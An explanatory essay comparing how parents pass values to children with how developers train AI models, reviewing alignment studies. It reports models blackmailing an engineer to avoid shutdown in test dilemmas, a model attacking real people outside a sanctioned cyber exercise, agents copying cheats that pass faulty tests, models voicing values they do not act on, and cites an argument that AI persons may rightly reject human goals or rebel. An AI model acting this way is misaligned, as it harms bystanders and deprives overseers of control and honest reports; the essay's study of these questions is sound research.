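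*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work by fixed rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They midtrained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later required a more expensive crew, the model followed it 90% of the time.

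The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning, but in 164 of the examples (2%) the charter conflicted with the lowest price and the clerk chose the cheaper crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. It also became more sensitive to cost, following the charter less often as the charter's choice became more expensive.

The 2% of examples that had this large effect were the only ones that showed which motive should take priority, and they all favored the cheaper crew. Similarly, a father who praises generosity may act on most days in ways that fit both generosity and self-interest. His daughter learns which matters more to him on the few days when being generous means giving something up.

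In another version, 10% of the examples favored the charter, 10% favored the lowest price, and the rest were consistent with both. This mix is closer to a home where the parents openly disagree, and it weakened whichever motive the model had learned in midtraining.

The same reasoning applies to examples that developers write to illustrate a specification. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations lead to the same response. Such examples don't teach a model what to do when those considerations conflict.

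Rewards can also weaken a specification's influence, even when they don't contradict it. When Baines and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning on assignments that fitted both motives, the charter documents had much less effect, although the rewards didn't favor low prices over the charter. In a model that answered without first reasoning in writing, the documents raised charter-following by 34% after fine-tuning but by only 8% after reinforcement learning.

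The evidence that contradictions are a cause is stronger in AI training than in families, where genes and arithmetic could explain much of the apparent effect of disagreement. But the AI evidence comes mainly from one invented task, and most conditions had only one training run. The comparison is also imperfect because a mother and father influence a child over the same years, while in the charter experiment the conflicting message came last. Changes in the fine-tuning examples also had more effect in that experiment than even large changes in the amount of midtraining.

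### Explaining why a principle matters

Anthropic and OpenAI now both try to teach models principles that apply beyond specific instructions. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic's January 2026 document moved from rigid rules toward reasoning from principles, though it kept some absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published that October, reorganized the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

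Anthropic's experiments suggest that models behave better when their training examples include reasons for good behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Fine-tuning a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

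The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of examples, so the difference must come from something else in its answers. The reasons it gave may not account for all of it. To produce the second set, the researchers gave the model that wrote the answers extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to oppose deception, and these may have improved the answers in other ways.

A second dataset strengthens the case for reasons. In it, users faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant only advised them. About 3 million tokens of this material worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger with examples of resisting temptation, although the advice looked much less like the test.

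Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the reasons a model is given for examples can determine what it learns from them. They first trained one copy of a model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, as a liking for affordable things. They trained another copy on documents that explained the same preferences as a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and fashion, while the second favored pro-American political positions.

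According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*, the training documents had to explain the behavior as a direct result of the value. It was not enough for the two to appear together in the text.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to dilemmas like those in Anthropic's tests. Training on documents explaining the specification, followed by fine-tuning, cut bad behavior from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning alone, on examples that included written reasoning, cut it to 48% and 14%. But with many more of these examples, the second model did almost as well without the documents.

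They also compared reasons with more detailed rules. Three specifications shared five rules, but one added explanations and another added subrules of about the same total length. Both additions reduced bad behavior, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify causing harm. In one model, the rate of this failure fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Some of the benefit of giving reasons may therefore come simply from giving more guidance.

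The likeness to household conditions is only partial, because few of the family studies measured whether parents explained their views. The closest match is Grusec and Goodnow's theory, in which a child must understand a parent's message and then accept it. Another parallel is that a model that has learned a principle can apply it to cases missing from its training, just as children whose parents hold consistent views across issues can guess parental opinions they have never heard.

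Models don't always apply principles this way. Baines and colleagues included all seven clauses of their charter in the midtraining documents but demonstrated only five in fine-tuning. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing any clerk following them. In a separate test with an invented programming language, models became less likely to use the undemonstrated rules as fine-tuning on the other rules went on. Stated principles seem to need support from practice, as they may in religious families.

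### Knowing a rule and following it

The charter experiment also separates perceiving a parent's view from adopting it, which are hard to tell apart in families. Fine-tuning on the 164 conflicting examples cut charter-following from 90% to 13% but hardly changed the model's answers about the charter. Both versions answered questions about the rules about equally well, and both gave answers that favored following rules over making a profit, so a researcher who only interviewed them would have thought they had the same values.

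Family researchers can't make this comparison as cleanly, because projecting one's own values onto a family member can look like adopting theirs. Baines and colleagues knew exactly what the charter required, and they could observe the model's choices separately from its statements.

A more serious example occurred in July 2026, during cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the tests (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

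In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

This doesn't quite fit the two-step model of perception and adoption. During the task, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It may have known the rule, and in some sense followed it, but failed to recognize that it applied. Or the reasoning may have been an excuse for an attack it was going to make anyway. A teenager who opposes stealing but insists that downloading films isn't theft presents the same puzzle. Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the model's training, and its pre-release tests had shown no sign of misbehavior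 this severe.

Knowledge and behavior usually go together. Kutasov and colleagues trained a range of experimental models on documents about the constitution, and those that recalled it better also tended to do better on the blackmail test. But the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The two questions are similar to asking a daughter for her mother's opinion and then for her own. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released to the public.

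This comparison is the closest in structure. It also suggests that researchers in both fields should measure how the child or model behaves when following a rule means giving something up, as well as its statements.

### Models that share a starting point

Biological children resemble their parents more than adopted children do, partly because they share genes. The nearest counterpart in AI to shared genes is a shared base model, the pretrained system from which developers build different assistants.

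Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that traits can pass between such models through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes names cats. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when the teacher and student had different base models.

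This looks like genetic inheritance, because relatedness matters and nobody teaches the trait openly. But a child gets genes directly from a parent, while the student acquired the teacher's obsession through training. The obsession came from an instruction to the teacher and was not part of their shared base model. The shared base acts more like a moderator, because it determines whether the student picks up the trait from output that seems unrelated to it.

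The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If that is right, a shared base model would not be enough to pass on a trait.

Developers use existing models to write training material for new ones, as Anthropic does with Claude. They can remove documents that express the wrong values, but that would not stop a trait from passing to the new model through documents that seem harmless.

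### Warmth

Warmth has no established counterpart in AI training. A reward is a score for a particular answer, so it differs from the warmth a parent shows in comforting a child who has done badly. None of these experiments varied anything like affection between a developer and a model.

Some training involves warmth, but as a trait that the developer wants the model to show, whereas closeness in families refers to the warmth that a child receives from a parent. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behavior also improved in areas outside the training and held up under adversarial pressure. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 stories, many of them about AI characters who set healthy boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations.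 Adding these stories reduced bad behavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

Researchers could look for a counterpart to parental warmth by writing two sets of documents with the same values and reasons, one addressing the model kindly and the other coldly, and training a copy of the model on each. Even if the copy trained on the kind documents followed the values more closely, imitation might explain the result. A model trained on kind text tends to produce kind text, and that alone could improve its behavior in many tests.

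## Where does the comparison between children and AI successors break down?

Children eventually take over their parents' jobs, votes and institutions. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in May 2026 that the company wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them" (Torres, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, 2026). Others expect AI systems to take over human roles whatever developers intend, and some regard these systems as humanity's next generation.

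### AI systems as descendants

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that human-level AI systems will be "literally our descendants". He counts as a gene anything that shapes the behavior of a person and their descendants, and by this definition most human genes have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AI systems human culture, including humor, friendship and law, and those systems will pass it on when they help build their successors. Hanson thinks fighting AI systems because they seem strange would be an evolutionary mistake, since natural selection favors creatures that help their descendants, even very different ones.

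In a 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion", Hanson replaced "AI" with "descendant" in a warning about AI and argued that the warning still made sense. Any generation with more power and different values could destroy what its predecessors cared about, which is why parents have long tried to imprint their values on their children.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a different argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. Sutton concluded that AI systems or AI-enhanced people will inevitably succeed us, and that we can choose whether to think of them as our offspring. Patel accepted all four premises, but kinship with our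 successors did little to reassure him. He pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing over power.

Hanson's definition of "descendants" is also too broad to settle who should inherit. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* includes novels and even, technically, pebbles that someone has kicked in the same direction. Hanson accepts that some descendants deserve more support than others, and one criterion is how little they hurt other descendants. People who fear AI doubt that it would meet this criterion.

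The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's complaint in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. In his reconstruction, people fear AI systems more than future humans because they expect AI systems to be more likely to kill everyone or build a future worth almost nothing. If both expectations are false, the extra fear is prejudice. Family research can't show whether these expectations are false, because it measures how far children differ from their parents on subjects such as political party and church, and even children who differ greatly are still human.

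### Losing influence step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. Companies and governments have served people partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labor and thinking, that need disappears, and voting and consumer choice lose their influence. A loss of control in one area can speed up losses in others, since economic power shapes politics and culture.

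Successful transmission from developer to model does not protect against this danger. Even if every model followed its specification, one that faithfully served a company would do nothing for the public if the company no longer depended on the public.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Sutton's argument also relies on this assumption. A slowdown would give people more time to notice what they were losing, but it wouldn't by itself restore influence they had already lost.

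Kulveit is also skeptical of the family comparison. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea of AI systems as our children spreads because it comforts people who build AI despite knowing the risks. That may explain the idea's popularity, but it isn't evidence that the idea is wrong. The essay ends with more relevant objections, including that most people want their own children to inherit the future and haven't been asked to agree to anything else.

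### A second attempt

Parents who discover that their 17-year-old son is a habitual liar can't start again with a different upbringing, whereas developers can retrain a model. Developers also choose nearly all of a model's training material, although they can't read most of the internet text in it.

Suppose, for illustration, that one training run in four produces a model without an intended value, and that tests catch 80% of these failures. A developer who discards the failures caught and trains again would keep 75 good models and 5 bad ones out of every 100 runs, so about 6% of the models in use would lack the value. If one child in four lacked it, the figure would stay at 25%, because parents cannot start over.

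Much of this advantage disappears if the developer keeps adjusting the training until a model passes the same tests, because the model may learn to pass them without acquiring the value. If the tests then caught only 20% of failures, 20 bad models would remain alongside the 75 good ones, making up 21% of the remaining models.

Askell and colleagues say Claude should not undermine human oversight, partly because training is imperfect and people need to find and correct harmful values before they spread. People also need to keep the power to make those corrections. A hospital that has dismissed the staff a model replaced can't easily switch the model off if it turns out to be dishonest.

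### Needs that children share with their parents

A daughter who rejects her parents' party still needs food, housing and medical care, and will need support in old age. These needs limit which policies she is likely to support. Family surveys don't count them as transmission because nearly everyone has them. A slope of .5 for party therefore describes families that already have much in common. With an AI system, the same slope could accompany much larger differences, including on matters nobody thought to ask about.

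Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Ideas have always needed living people to hold and spread them, so a culture that ruined its members tended to die out with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on their paper, accepts that this limit would no longer apply once AI made human labor obsolete.

In an exchange Lantz published in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson predicted that our descendants will be well adapted to their circumstances. When another participant, Katja, worried about AI systems that only want profit, Hanson replied that people want profit too. But people also want to breathe clean air and see their children grow up, and a business owner who poisons the river has to live near it. An AI model doesn't need clean water to drink, although training on human writing may teach it to care about clean water.

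### One model, many copies

Parents who fail to pass on a value usually fail in different ways, and many of their failures cancel out, as they did in the Michigan students' average ratings of social groups. Copies of a single model all inherit the same training error, so it doesn't cancel out.

Suppose that each of 1,000 children has a 10% chance of growing up dishonest, independently of the others. About 100 will, and nearly always between 80 and 120. Now suppose that a developer trains one model that has a 10% chance of being dishonest, and runs 1,000 copies of it. The average is still 100 dishonest copies, but there is a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of 1,000. A society can cope with 100 dishonest officials if the other 900 catch them, but it may not cope if all 1,000 are dishonest.

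The contrast is weaker in practice. Children of one generation hear the same news and can go wrong together, and companies use models from several developers. A shared error is also easier to correct, because the developer only has to find it once. Sutton suggested that copies of an AI might learn separately and then merge what they have learned, which has no counterpart in families, and that one of them could bring back a hidden goal.

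### Saying the right things

Children and AI models can both pretend to share the values they are taught. Carlsmith said in another interview with Patel that what people or models say doesn't have to reflect what drives their choices. Patel answered that making children pretend seems to work. He said parents punish a child for saying things that go against their culture's values, and over time the child becomes like them.

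Family researchers have an advantage in finding out whether a child holds her parents' values, because they can interview a teenager in private and nobody has spent years rewarding her for giving the interviewer the right answers. A developer's training directly shapes the answers that researchers would use as evidence. Anthropic asked several models whether they endorsed the constitution that Askell and colleagues wrote. Claude Mythos Preview endorsed it in all 25 of its responses, and each time pointed out the circularity of asking a model to judge a document used in its own training. Two smaller models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, explicitly endorsed it in only 48% and 16% of responses, respectively. A model could say yes because it holds these values or because it has only learned to say so. Choices in which following the rule means giving something up, as in the charter experiment, are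 better evidence.

### The company that models keep

Children from political homes may leave their parents' party after meeting people who disagree. Models also encounter new influences after training, especially when many AI agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

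The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. They had instructions not to bypass tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, for example by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automated system labeled "accepted" if they passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

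These figures probably exaggerate the effect of seeing the cheat. Agents may have been more likely to cheat on some problems than others, and teams working on those problems would have had more cheats to see. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and that sentence alone raised cheating among single agents to 44%. In a fairer comparison, Vaid planted cheats in the record, and the effect was still very large. A single planted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1.

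Disapproval often failed to stop agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if the cheat had no label, and only 20% of agents cheated, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat. Because of the acceptance label, this resembles a first job where the boss approves of cutting corners more than it resembles peer pressure among teenagers.

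Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbors' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The spread wasn't inevitable, since none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated.

Bad company has a less lasting effect on a model than on a child, at least for now. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The experiments didn't change the models, so a new conversation mostly removed the influence. Vaid leaves open whether the effect would last if accepted cheats entered a shared memory or the training data for later models.

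Training may make some models more resistant to copying cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models are more resistant may depend on the task. Vaid's study also used only programming problems with one faulty test each.

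### Is faithful transmission a good thing?

Household conditions that strengthen transmission can spread bad values as well as good ones. Among the parents with steady views whose children shared their views on race in 1965, some opposed integration and others supported it. Extra training documents can also spread good or bad values to an AI, depending on the conduct they recommend.

The main argument for high fidelity, meaning that a model closely adopts the values its developer intended, is that mistakes by powerful successors could be irreversible. Patel argued by analogy that parents shouldn't plan for a son to become president, but they can teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm, in case he ever has power. Sutton asked whether everyone could agree on any values. Patel doubted it, but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

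The argument against having an AI copy its developer's values exactly is that the developer may be wrong. If every child in 1965 had copied their parents' values exactly, families that opposed integration would have passed that opposition down for generations. Askell and colleagues admit that parts of their thinking may later look "deeply wrong". A company could also impose mistaken values on far more people than a parent could.

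Some philosophers object to instilling values in AI systems even if the values are good. *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) argues that AI systems with a moral standing like ours should have enough self-respect to reject human goals, and even to rebel if people oppress them badly enough. Like children, they should have a long period in which to explore their makers' values and perhaps reject them. The argument applies only to AI systems that are persons, and Schwitzgebel doesn't expect anyone to work out within 20 years which systems qualify. Pruss (2026) goes further, arguing that it is wrong to make a person to serve any purpose of ours, even if the purpose is for that person to live freely, so giving AI persons more freedom would not make it right to create them.

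Sutton's case for granting autonomy to advanced AI doesn't depend on personhood. At a 2023 event that Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that doing so may be desirable and even necessary. He also told Patel that children will always develop values that seem strange to their parents, but agreed that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with a succession that most people have not chosen.

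However, children can depart from their parents' values without having chosen their own. A son who wants to vote like his mother but is wrong about her party hasn't thought for himself. Parents who want their children to choose for themselves hope the children will understand the family's values before deciding whether to keep them. A model that cheats because a faulty test rewarded cheating is more like the mistaken son, so the case for letting successors choose their own values is not a reason for developers to tolerate training errors.

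Developers could instead aim for high fidelity on a few values, such as honesty and accepting correction, and leave more room for judgment elsewhere. People could then revise the other values if they turned out to be wrong, but only if they recognized the error, which they may not do if they share it. Schwitzgebel would also object that a person designed always to accept correction lacks self-respect.
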